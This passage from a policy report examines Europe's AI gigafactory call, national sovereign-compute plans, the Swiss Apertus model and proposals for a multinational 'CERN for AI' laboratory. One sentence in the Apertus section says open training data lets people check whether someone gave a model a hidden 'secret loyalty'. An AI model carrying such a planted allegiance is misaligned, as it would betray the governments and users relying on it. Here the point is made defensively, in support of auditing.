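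The same limit determines how much of a facility the public could have. Before the call, EuroHPC JU told member states that their share would also be capped at 17 per cent. The final call has much the same effect, because states that promise more than the EU is contributing to a facility must reduce their contributions to match it. They can keep the excess only to buy additional computing time, and then EU law on government aid to companies applies. Without such purchases, the two public shares together can equal at most 34 per cent of the equipment's cost.

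The public would probably get less than 34 per cent of the computing time, because the price of an hour also has to cover the building, electricity, staff and interest. Suppose the equipment for the first phase of a large facility costs €1.2 billion, and these other costs add another €1.2 billion over five years. The EU and the states together spend €400 million, which is a third of the equipment cost but only a sixth of the total. If the operator charges everyone just enough to cover its costs, the public gets a sixth of the computing time, equivalent to about 6,700 of the facility's 40,000 H100 equivalents.

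The true public share could be higher, because EuroHPC JU expects large discounts in return for its early commitment, or lower, because the ready-made services cost the operator more to provide than bare chips do. The first-phase payments are also fixed sums, so the share they cover depends on how much the facility spends. If a medium-sized facility spends €1 billion on equipment, the EU's €100 million covers 10 per cent and the two public contributions together cover 20 per cent.

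If all seven facilities were built to their full minimum size, the public would have the equivalent of about 204,000 of 600,000 H100s at the 34 per cent ceiling. That is more than eight times the capacity of JUPITER, but it would be spread over at least seven sites, and the public would have at most 34,000 at a large facility that met only the minimum. In the first phase alone, the public would have at most about 75,000. Either amount would be enough to run models for many public users, but it is much less clear whether any one site could train a strong new model.

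### The size requirement

The regulation expects a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factories have. Based on JUPITER, which has the equivalent of 24,000 H100s, that means 72,000 to 96,000. The call rounds these figures up to minimums of 75,000 for a medium-sized facility and 100,000 for a large one.

The number of physical chips would be smaller, because the call requires bidders to use the latest hardware and scores them higher for doing so. The call also asks for enough electrical capacity to grow, with 120 megawatts for a medium-sized facility in the second phase and 150 for a large one. EuroHPC JU's indicative range for the first phase begins at 15 megawatts for 25,000 H100 equivalents, or 600 watts each. At that rate, 120 megawatts could power 200,000 H100 equivalents, well above the minimum.

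A consortium may divide a gigafactory between several sites, even in different countries, but at least one site has to reach 75,000 H100 equivalents by the second phase. A large facility could have 75,000 in one member state and 25,000 in another, joined by fast fibre-optic links. The minimum prevents governments from calling a collection of small data centres a gigafactory. Allowing several sites lets smaller countries host part of a project they could not afford alone, and EuroHPC JU gives extra credit to bids that serve several countries.

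### A deadline that keeps moving

Companies seemed eager to build gigafactories at first. The Commission received more than 70 expressions of interest when it asked for them in 2025, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the response "overwhelming". These expressions cost little to submit and did not commit anyone to raising the several billion euros a gigafactory requires.

EuroHPC JU had hoped to open the competition in February 2026. In April, *EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026) reported that the project was at risk of stalling because of budget limits, delays and its dependence on Nvidia. The competition opened on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November.

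On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids was less serious than it sounds, because consortia preparing a project of this size have little reason to submit three weeks early and can keep improving their offers until the last day.

The later extensions reveal more about what was going wrong. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders in Lot 1 until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. Bidders can't produce a sensible financial plan until they know how much compute a government will buy. Some countries were ready. France, for example, had promised on the day the call opened to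 order €100 million of compute. The Czech Republic, in the same lot, was slower, and Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* blamed bureaucracy for delaying its project.

Lot 2 kept its December deadline for a few more weeks. Then, on 30 November, El Derecho carried a Europa Press report citing unnamed sources who said bidders in this lot would have until 30 December to prepare their offers. Chip requirements may partly explain the delay. On 19 November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive products and made Spain's bid harder.

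The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and for construction to begin that year. If the contracts are signed in mid-2027 and the builders use all 18 months, the first facilities will open at the end of 2028. They are very unlikely to reach full size before 2029, because the second-phase money isn't available until 2028 at the earliest and each consortium then has up to a year to expand.

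The delays so far are fairly short. Lot 1 has slipped by twelve weeks and Lot 2 by seven, which is not unusual for a multibillion-euro project involving 18 governments. Waiting may help a little, since a consortium that ordered its chips too early to meet the deadline could open with outdated ones.

### Letters of intent with American chip firms

The chips will be mostly American, at least at first, as Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and presents the letters as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the letters should give the consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware".

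The letters of intent could help a consortium compete with far larger customers for scarce chips. Having three suppliers also gives bidders some protection if one supplier runs short or raises its prices, but not against an American export ban, which would apply to all three. A letter of intent usually isn't a binding contract, and even a binding contract would not override such a ban.

The scoring system partly addresses this risk. Evaluators give up to 8 of the 100 technical points for the security of a bid's supply chain. The technical points make up 40 per cent of the first part of the evaluation, so supply security accounts for 3.2 per cent of that part. Bidders can earn these points by obtaining letters of intent from major suppliers and showing that they will comply with export controls. A plan to stock spare parts might also help, because the criterion covers disruption during operation.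 But a consortium has little reason to spend tens of millions of euros on spare accelerators for such a small part of its score.

A larger share, 12 per cent of the first part, goes to what the EU calls added value, which includes strategic autonomy and control over technology. Bidders must also plan to have cloud and AI software that Europeans control working within four years of opening. A facility that opened at the end of 2028 would have until the end of 2032, a year before the first-phase payments finish. European software would make it easier to keep a facility running without American engineers, but the operator would still need replacements for broken chips. The call only encourages bidders to consider European chip designs by the second phase.

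### Is there enough European demand?

The public sector will buy at most about a third of a gigafactory's capacity, and perhaps much less, so the consortium has to sell the rest. Bidders must show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. People disagree about whether enough of those customers will be European.

In their regulation, the EU's governments cite "ever-growing demand" for AI computing facilities and argue that science and industry will need a lot of computing power to make major discoveries. They also expect regions that can develop frontier models to attract the best researchers and companies. On this view, some demand doesn't appear today because the machines aren't available, and a start-up that could get 10,000 chips in Europe would train models it doesn't attempt now. The June cut-off may have strengthened this argument, because it gave companies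 a reason to pay more for computing power under European law.

*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the digital-policy organisation Open Future, is more doubtful. It points out that the call lets "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, act as anchor customers, and infers that European demand may not be enough at first to make the facilities profitable. European data centre operators already lease much of their new space to these three companies because such contracts pay back the investment faster. The programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology companies, but it could therefore end up relying on them for income.

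Open Future also questions whether Europe needs gigafactories. Even if European companies use much more AI, they might mostly adapt existing models and run them on smaller machines close to their users. Very large facilities are most useful to organisations that train very large models, and Europe has few such organisations. By building gigafactories before the need for them is clear, the EU would push European AI towards training very large models.

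EuroHPC JU has partly anticipated the objection by requiring any consortium that begins with a few big customers to explain how and when it will bring in more European ones. Nobody can yet tell whether these plans will work. The slow bidding is weak evidence either way, because unfinished national budgets and uncertainty about chips would have caused delays even if demand were strong. The contracts that bidders submit with their offers will be much better evidence, especially if they show European companies committing their own money for several years.

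Strong demand would leave the gigafactories with no spare chips for a government facing a cut-off, so it would not necessarily make them a better reserve. Weak demand would leave spare chips, but an operator with too few customers might go bankrupt or sell more of its capacity to the hyperscalers. Deliberately keeping some chips idle would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to pay for them.

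## National sovereign-compute plans

Many governments have compute plans separate from the EU's gigafactories. Britain, Japan and Switzerland run public research machines, and Canada intends to build one. India and South Korea mostly pay for chips that private companies operate, while the Gulf states have partnered with American firms. In an emergency, a public body that runs its own machine could stop other work on it without renegotiating a commercial contract. But almost all of these plans depend on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

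### Canada's planned supercomputer

Canada's 2024 federal budget committed C$2 billion to compute over five years. According to the OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026), the money is for attracting private investment in data centres, building public supercomputers, and helping companies pay for computing time.

The public would have most control over the supercomputer. ISED, the federal industry ministry, may pay up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27, for its design, construction and operation, according to the ministry's *Program guide*. The machine must be located in Canada and be under Canadian governance. Digital Policy Alert reports that only Canadian non-profits, universities and colleges, or groups they lead, could apply to build it. It is intended for researchers and companies doing research and development. The Government of Canada's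 *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) also describes the infrastructure as Canadian-owned. Canada would therefore be in a stronger position than the EU, which will get access to its gigafactories through contracts with private operators.

The budget is fairly small, though. C$890 million (about €550 million) is roughly an eighth of what the EU expects a single gigafactory to cost, and it also has to cover years of operation.

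Applications closed on 1 June 2026. A few days later, just before the US order took Anthropic's two models offline, the Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, "AI for All". In it, ministers say they want compute under Canadian control and Canadian law, instead of platforms that can be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". They promise a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031, seven years after the budget that first funded the plan, so it won't help in a cut-off before then.

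Most of the new capacity would be private. The government wants to use its own computing needs, and those of industry, to attract investors to large Canadian data centres. Its prospective partners have proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, which could eventually grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The government was still finalising these partnerships when it published the strategy. The government cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030. The 850 megawatts would meet about 15 per cent of that, and the government expects large cloud companies to supply much of the rest. Many Canadian companies would therefore still depend on operators that answer to a foreign government.

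HTN's *National AI strategy for Canada announces billions in investment across sovereign compute* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized firms will also get C$700 million for access to public compute. That should help them now, but a subsidy for computing time doesn't necessarily add any chips. The strategy acknowledges that factories outside Canada make almost all of the country's GPUs. The government's plans for domestic chipmaking build on a photonics centre, which is far from making chips that compete with Nvidia's.

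### Research machines in Britain and Japan

Britain's AI Research Resource is already running. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and cost £225 million. It opened fully in July 2025, less than two years after the government announced it. A smaller machine in Cambridge, Dawn, started with about 1,000 Intel accelerators. The universities of Bristol and Cambridge run the machines, and researchers and small companies can apply for free time. When ministers announced Isambard-AI, they promised the government's own AI safety researchers priority access. An emergency plan would need to give hospitals and cyber defenders similar priority.

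In 2025 the government promised £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. That would bring it to roughly 110,000 H100 equivalents, slightly above the minimum for one of the EU's large gigafactories.

Japan has a comparable public machine, ABCI 3.0, which the state research institute AIST opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. H200s have more memory than H100s but do arithmetic at about the same speed. Researchers and companies pay to use ABCI 3.0.

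The Japanese government has also subsidized private compute. In 2024 the economy ministry offered five companies up to ¥72.5 billion for AI supercomputers under an economic-security law, with the largest share going to the cloud company Sakura Internet. In December 2025 Japanese media reported a plan to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company that would develop a large domestic model. SoftBank was among the company's expected backers. These subsidies strengthen Japanese operators, but the operators' customers will already be using the machines when an emergency begins.

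### Public money and private chips in India and South Korea

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years, a little under half of it for compute. When eligible start-ups, researchers and public bodies use private cloud companies' chips, the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill. This let India expand quickly. The government originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs, and by the end of 2025 its official count was about 38,000.

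Those GPUs are spread among many companies, but the government can concentrate some of them on one project. In 2025 it gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to 4,096 H100s for six months to train an Indian model. Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

South Korea has announced far more chips, but most are for private companies. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply the country with more than 260,000, of which up to 50,000 are for the government's plans. Samsung, SK and Hyundai would each get about 50,000 for their own factories and data centres, and the internet company Naver would get 60,000. Counting all 260,000 as public compute would therefore overstate the government's allocation about fivefold.

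The government's confirmed purchases were much smaller. It budgeted 1.46 trillion won in 2025 for about 13,000 GPUs, which three Korean cloud companies buy, install and run. A consortium led by Samsung SDS is to build a national AI computing centre in the country's south-west, planned to open in 2028.

South Korea has gone further than most countries in paying for models as well as hardware. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to develop domestic models and gave them computing time, data and help with recruitment. It planned to drop the weakest after regular evaluations. In January 2026 LG, SK Telecom and Upstage passed, while NC AI and Naver's cloud division did not. Evaluators objected that Naver's model used a component from Qwen, a Chinese model family. The government added another start-up, Motif Technologies, in February.

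The Korean rule is stricter than it needs to be to protect against a cut-off, but it makes sense as a way to develop skills. A team that can train every part of a model would cope better if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

### The Gulf states' American partners

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and energy, and have used them to attract American firms. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has made deals with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and xAI.

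The US government decides how fast these projects can grow. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A full allocation would provide as much compute as nearly 90,000 H100s, more than any public research machine in Europe has.

But neither country could count on using it after a cut-off. At Stargate UAE, an American order could stop the chip supplier, the operators and the model developer at the same time. The Gulf states may still have some protection, because American companies would also lose the computing capacity they use there.

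### The plans compared

The table separates chips that governments have installed or bought from those they have only announced. Chip models differ, so the counts show rough scale, not an exact ranking.

| Country | Public money | Owner and operator | Main users | Installed or bought | Planned | Main foreign firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$2bn from 2024, including up to C$890m for the supercomputer programme | Non-profit or university-led group | Researchers, companies' R&D | No new national machine yet; applications closed June 2026 | Public supercomputer by 2031; 850 MW of mostly private compute by 2030 | Probably Nvidia |
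| UK | £225m for Isambard-AI; £1bn for expansion | Universities | Researchers, small firms | 5,448 GH200s and about 1,000 Intel chips by July 2025 | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 | Nvidia |
| India | About $1.25bn over five years, under half for compute | Private cloud firms | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | About 38,000 GPUs by end of 2025 | Further growth of the shared pool | Nvidia |
| South Korea | 1.46tn won in 2025 for GPUs | Mostly private cloud firms | Model teams, researchers, companies | About 13,000 GPUs bought in 2025 | Up to 50,000 public chips out of 260,000 | Nvidia |
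| Japan | Up to ¥72.5bn in 2024 subsidies; ¥1tn plan reported in 2025 | AIST for ABCI; private firms for subsidised machines | Researchers, companies | 6,128 H200s in ABCI since January 2025 | Large domestic model | Nvidia |
| UAE | State-backed investment through G42 | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | OpenAI, other firms, government | Up to 35,000 GB300s licensed in November 2025 | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 | Nvidia, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators |
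| Saudi Arabia | State investment through HUMAIN | HUMAIN and partners | Companies, government | Up to 35,000 GB300s licensed in November 2025 | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips | Nvidia |
| Switzerland | Public funding for Alps and Apertus | Public supercomputing centre | Researchers | 10,752 GH200s | Apertus 2.0 in 2027 | Nvidia |

Isambard-AI, ABCI 3.0 and the Swiss machine, Alps, together have about 22,300 H100-class chips. That is slightly fewer than JUPITER has on its own.

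Nvidia's position makes it harder for these countries to insure one another. If a Canadian data centre lost access to new chips because of a dispute with Washington, a British one might lend it computing time. But if the US stopped all exports of advanced chips, every machine in the table would begin to wear out at the same time. This includes Cambridge's machine, because Intel, which makes its chips, is also American.

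### From machine to model: Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has shown that a public supercomputer can produce a usable language model. Two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments choosing how to get a language model, traces the decision to build the Apertus model to the launch of the Alps supercomputer. Once the public had paid for about 11,000 suitable chips, researchers wanted to see whether they could train a large model on them. They also wanted more control over a technology they expected to become important.

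CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of GPU time to Apertus and related research, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. At an assumed commercial price of $2 an hour, that time would have cost about $20 million. The ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, also provided funding.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. The larger model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The main run used between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs and took about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI's Grok 4 took about 74 times as many operations to train. The Swiss team thinks it could repeat its run in about 90 days if everything worked, using 4,096 GPUs, or 38 per cent of those in the Alps supercomputer. The chips would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

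Getting everything to work was the hard part. CSCS had built Alps for many kinds of science, and its users had never run a complete training programme for a model this large. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the problems. Other users' work slowed down the shared storage, so the team moved its training data to faster drives. A feature in Nvidia's driver kept interrupting the processors, so the engineers switched it off until Nvidia fixed it. Long runs also crashed machines because of a fault in the Linux operating system, which the engineers worked around by modifying the Nvidia driver.

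Congestion in the network between the chips also caused trouble, because small control messages got stuck behind other traffic. CSCS and its industry partners found the cause and gave those messages a better route. After this and other improvements, the run achieved about 80 per cent of the potential speed-up from using 4,096 GPUs.

Staff from Nvidia and HPE, the American company that built Alps, co-wrote that account. Switzerland learned these skills while such help was available, and its engineers can now repeat much of the process alone, at least on the chips they already have. A country that tried to learn them only after an embargo might not get that help.

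CSCS can also change priorities quickly, because it divides Alps into clusters by software and staff can reassign chips between them without rewiring. They did this to speed up Apertus before a deadline. The same method could reassign chips from climate simulations to an emergency AI service, provided the government had decided beforehand whose work would stop.

Most developers of open-weight models publish only the weights. The Apertus team also published its code, the means to reconstruct its training data, and intermediate versions of the model. It used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including older copies of those sites. The text covered more than 1,800 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English. The team also left some tokens out of the error calculation during training, which made the model less likely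 to repeat long passages word for word.

This openness may be useful after a capture. People in any country can examine the data and the training process for signs that someone gave the model a secret loyalty. They might miss a well-hidden one, but they can inspect much more than a government that has licensed a closed American model can.

Apertus still relied on some foreign technology. The team adapted Nvidia's training software and used the Chinese model Qwen3-32B to help select and judge examples. For controversial topics, the researchers gave Qwen a Swiss charter of 11 principles and had it score possible answers from 1 to 9, then used the scores to help train Apertus. Beijing could not switch off this copy of Qwen, but any bias in its judgements could have affected Apertus. The Korean evaluators' objection to foreign components therefore has some force here, although Apertus's weights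 did not come from Qwen.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first version of Apertus, released in September 2025, with other downloadable models. Before the final stage of training, the 70-billion-weight model averaged 67.5 per cent on tests of general language understanding, against 67.3 for Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Apertus had the highest score of any model in the comparison on a test of everyday reasoning in several languages.

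The finished model did much worse on knowledge. It answered 69.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, both older models from 2024, scored 87.5 and 86.6. In early 2023, OpenAI had reported 70 per cent for GPT-3.5, a model behind the original ChatGPT. The test conditions weren't identical, but Apertus was clearly far from the frontier. It was also weak at mathematics and programming, partly because the team had not yet used reinforcement learning, training in which software rewards successful answers.

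An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes this estimate along with harsher comments from early users, some of whom called the model "unusable". The gap appears larger on MMLU, but Apertus does better at translation, so two years is a reasonable middle estimate.

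The universities and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, about 13 per cent as many as in the original run. It can now understand images and audio, and it can handle inputs four times as long as before. A new mode that lets the model reason before answering raised the smaller version's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

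The new version of Apertus is better than the first on nearly every test, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones. Artificialy told Ibrahim that Apertus remained behind other open-weight models at tasks with several steps. It would therefore be a poor replacement for Mythos in a hospital's cyber defence, which requires long sequences of correct actions. Liip, a Zurich software agency, found that Apertus gave more useful answers than before but still added claims that its sources did not support. Liip had not used it for any client.

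Apertus's developers had a different aim. In the release announcement, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). The canton of Ticino already uses it to translate sensitive documents on its own system, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. People have downloaded it more than four million times. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments, which is a better indication of use.

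These services could continue during a cut-off because their operators have the weights. CSCS has also started running Apertus as an online service for Swiss academics, so its staff have practice serving a model to users as well as training one. Extending the service to ministries and hospitals would take chips away from other science. Apertus already uses a large share of Switzerland's public compute, and its community lead admits that people disagree about whether it should.

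The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. Alps could handle another training run the size of the first, and the engineers should lose less time to faults. But frontier models have improved a lot since 2025, so repeating the old run more efficiently wouldn't close the gap.

### What Canada and Germany have agreed to share

Switzerland did most of this alone, but Canada and Germany have said they want to work together. On 14 February 2026, their digital ministers signed a joint declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists secure compute, research and training for AI workers as the main areas of cooperation. The two governments also hope to involve other trusted countries and reduce their dependence on foreign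 technology.

The agreement between Canada and Germany is a declaration of intent and doesn't commit either government to any shared compute. It includes no budget, number of chips or joint machine, and gives neither country a right to use the other's data centres in an emergency. It could still lead to something more useful. Canada has plenty of low-emission electricity and wants partners for its data centres, while Germany already hosts JUPITER and will help to pay for the EU's larger gigafactories. A simple first step would be for each country to promise to run the other's essential services if the other loses its compute. Even that would require agreed priorities, compatible software and copies of the models in both countries.

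Companies from the two countries made a more concrete deal in April, when the Canadian developer Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and was a major Aleph Alpha shareholder, committed $600 million in future financing and agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round.

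Combining their customers and researchers could give the two firms a better chance of keeping up with larger rivals. But the announced commitment is money for a company and includes no pool of chips that the Canadian and German governments could use. Even if Cohere spent all $600 million on compute, that would cover only about a tenth of the expected cost of one EU gigafactory. Each government would still need its own contract with Cohere to be sure of having the company's models, and somewhere to run them, during a cut-off.

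## Proposals for a joint multinational AI laboratory

Canada and Germany have agreed to cooperate on AI without sharing computers. More ambitious proposals would have several countries build a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes it as a way to pool money and expertise for research on a scale that no single country could afford. Frontier AI has become similarly expensive, but people who call for a "CERN for AI" want very different institutions.

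### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, traces the idea of a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who raised it at a summit in the city in 2017. The Simon Institute, also in Geneva, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. According to a comment on the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the institute found that the label has four meanings.

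Some people want public research facilities as a counterweight to commercial laboratories. *CERN for AI*, by CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, calls for publicly owned and operated infrastructure. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* reports that the confederation imagined an institute with up to 800 researchers. Others want a safety institute. Marcus's *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* emphasises safety research and cites leading scientists who doubt that making models more capable will be enough to make them safe.

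The label can also mean a European competitor to the American companies, or a joint project to build frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes centralising frontier training in one facility supervised by an inspection agency. In remarks quoted by New Savanna (2026), Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, similarly imagines the world's best researchers taking the "final steps" of AI development together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists.

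A safety institute would need only enough compute to test other people's models, so it would do little for a hospital that had lost access to AI. Shared research machines could run models already downloaded. Only a competitor or a joint builder would give its members new models after a long cut-off.

### A European laboratory for trustworthy AI

The idea entered EU politics in July 2024, when European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. That September, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, announced a detailed plan in *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024).

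*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, advises Europe not to compete with American developers at their own methods, because those companies have more compute and years of confidential experience. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI. One might try to prove mathematically that a system cannot leave specified limits, and another might study what happens inside a model when it answers. The laboratory would also train large general-purpose models, partly to earn money and partly because its engineers would need the practice.

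The laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two accelerators. This equals roughly a million H100s, or ten times the minimum for one of the EU's large gigafactories. Juijn and colleagues want at most five campuses, because spreading the chips across every member state would slow training too much. Researchers would work together at a single separate site, in a city that could attract them.

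The superchips would cost €13 billion, at €65,000 each. Networking would add about €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment €6.5 billion. Employing 3,000 staff for three years, at an average of €500,000 a year each, would cost €4.5 billion. Electricity and other operating costs would bring the total to €31.5 billion, within a published range of €30–35 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares this to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The money could come from joint EU borrowing, like that used during the pandemic, or from a mix of governments and companies. If the research failed, the laboratory could rent out its chips.

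In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) recommend setting up the laboratory as an EU joint undertaking, the legal form that EuroHPC JU already has. The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would set strategy, with votes partly weighted by investment, and an executive director would run daily operations. Programme directors would have a lot of freedom, as they do at DARPA, the American defence research agency.

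The laboratory would publish a model's weights if this seemed safe. If publication became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models private and sell access to those models over the internet.

Members would therefore depend on an online service again for the most capable models. Unlike Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, they would have votes in the organisation providing that service, but the host state would still physically control the machines.

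### A partnership whose members have yet to be chosen

The November 2025 Blueprint (Abecassis et al.) leaves more of these decisions open. Charles Martinet led the drafting, and the 29 authors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Blueprint proposes an alliance of middle powers to train frontier models, but it doesn't list the members or choose a legal form. It suggests a few core facilities, with members contributing money, computers, data or staff. Managers could act without waiting for every government to agree.

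Abecassis and colleagues assume, for illustration, that members would receive licences to the models, though the founders could also publish the models or run them centrally. The partnership would start by pooling machines that its members already have or plan to build, and it might rent compute in the meantime.

The Blueprint includes cost projections but no total budget. It estimates that the leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, while the cost of the leading cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extrapolate from past growth rates, and the Blueprint warns that this method has serious limitations. They also cover only one run and one cluster, whereas a developer has to keep paying for experiments, failed attempts and new chips.

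### The $500 billion version

A few days after the US order against Anthropic, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that an entire programme would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, doesn't expect governments to pay this, and he offers the essay both as a plan and as a demonstration of why the plan would never work.

The coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but Leicht doubts they would join reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees. The laboratory would work like a private company, with governments supplying most of the early money in return for shares. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company and keep domestic politics from slowing it down.

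| Part of Leicht's estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | $275–300bn |
| Payments to reduce political opposition | $80bn |
| Staff | $65bn |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | $25bn |
| Early compute, including public supercomputers | $25bn |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13bn |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3bn |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Some are guesses that don't quite fit together. For example, Leicht budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at his suggested $5–8 million a year each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would barely change the total, because more than half of it is for compute.

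Leicht thinks the laboratory would need at least 3 million Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. That is about as much as one major American developer has already scheduled, and 7.5 times as many chips as the Centre for Future Generations wanted. He expects the coalition to pay more per chip than the big American buyers do, because it would be inexperienced and entering a crowded market.

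The political payments would subsidise electricity, compensate people harmed by the project, and fund towns near the data centres. Leicht calls them "effectively a package of bribes". A coalition that lost public support halfway through would waste far more than $80 billion, which is the reason to include payments that may seem excessive in a laboratory's budget.

The hardest problem is getting the chips, since Washington could refuse to let Nvidia sell them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield": if the US blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold things the American industry needs, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Leicht admits this is highly risky. It would also use up leverage that could otherwise help the same countries secure access to American models.

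If all of this worked, he would expect the laboratory to produce a model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first clusters opened, and perhaps a frontier model within two years of launch. Coalition governments and security-sensitive companies would use its models first. The coalition might then restrict competition from American models while the laboratory built a business, and eventually sell its own models worldwide.

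This plan could leave its members more vulnerable before it made them safer. It would take over government supercomputers for research, leaving fewer chips for essential services in an emergency. It might also provoke the chip embargo its members feared.

| | Petropoulos and colleagues | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Frontier models and sovereignty | Parity with American developers |
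| Members | EU/EEA, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Middle powers, not listed | EU, Canada, Australia; others later |
| Legal form | EU joint undertaking | For founders to decide | Company with large public shareholdings |
| Compute | 200,000 GB200 superchips | Members' existing and planned machines | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips |
| Cost | €30–35bn over three years | No total given | About $500bn over four years |
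| Use of the models | Publish, license or sell access, depending on risk | Probably license to members | Supply members, then sell worldwide |

### The choice between dependency and weakness

The Blueprint makes the most explicit case for a joint laboratory. Its argument has five premises:

1. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, and no middle power can afford to stay at the frontier alone.
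2. A country that adopts their models becomes dependent. A foreign government could cut off or degrade the service, obtain sensitive data, or demand worse terms of trade.
3. A country that avoids their models becomes weak, as others pull ahead economically and militarily.
4. Open-weight models and national AI companies reduce the problem but leave a country behind the frontier.
5. Middle powers have enough compute, talent and data between them to train frontier models.

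Abecassis and colleagues conclude that a multinational partnership is the only affordable way to reach the frontier and protect sovereignty.

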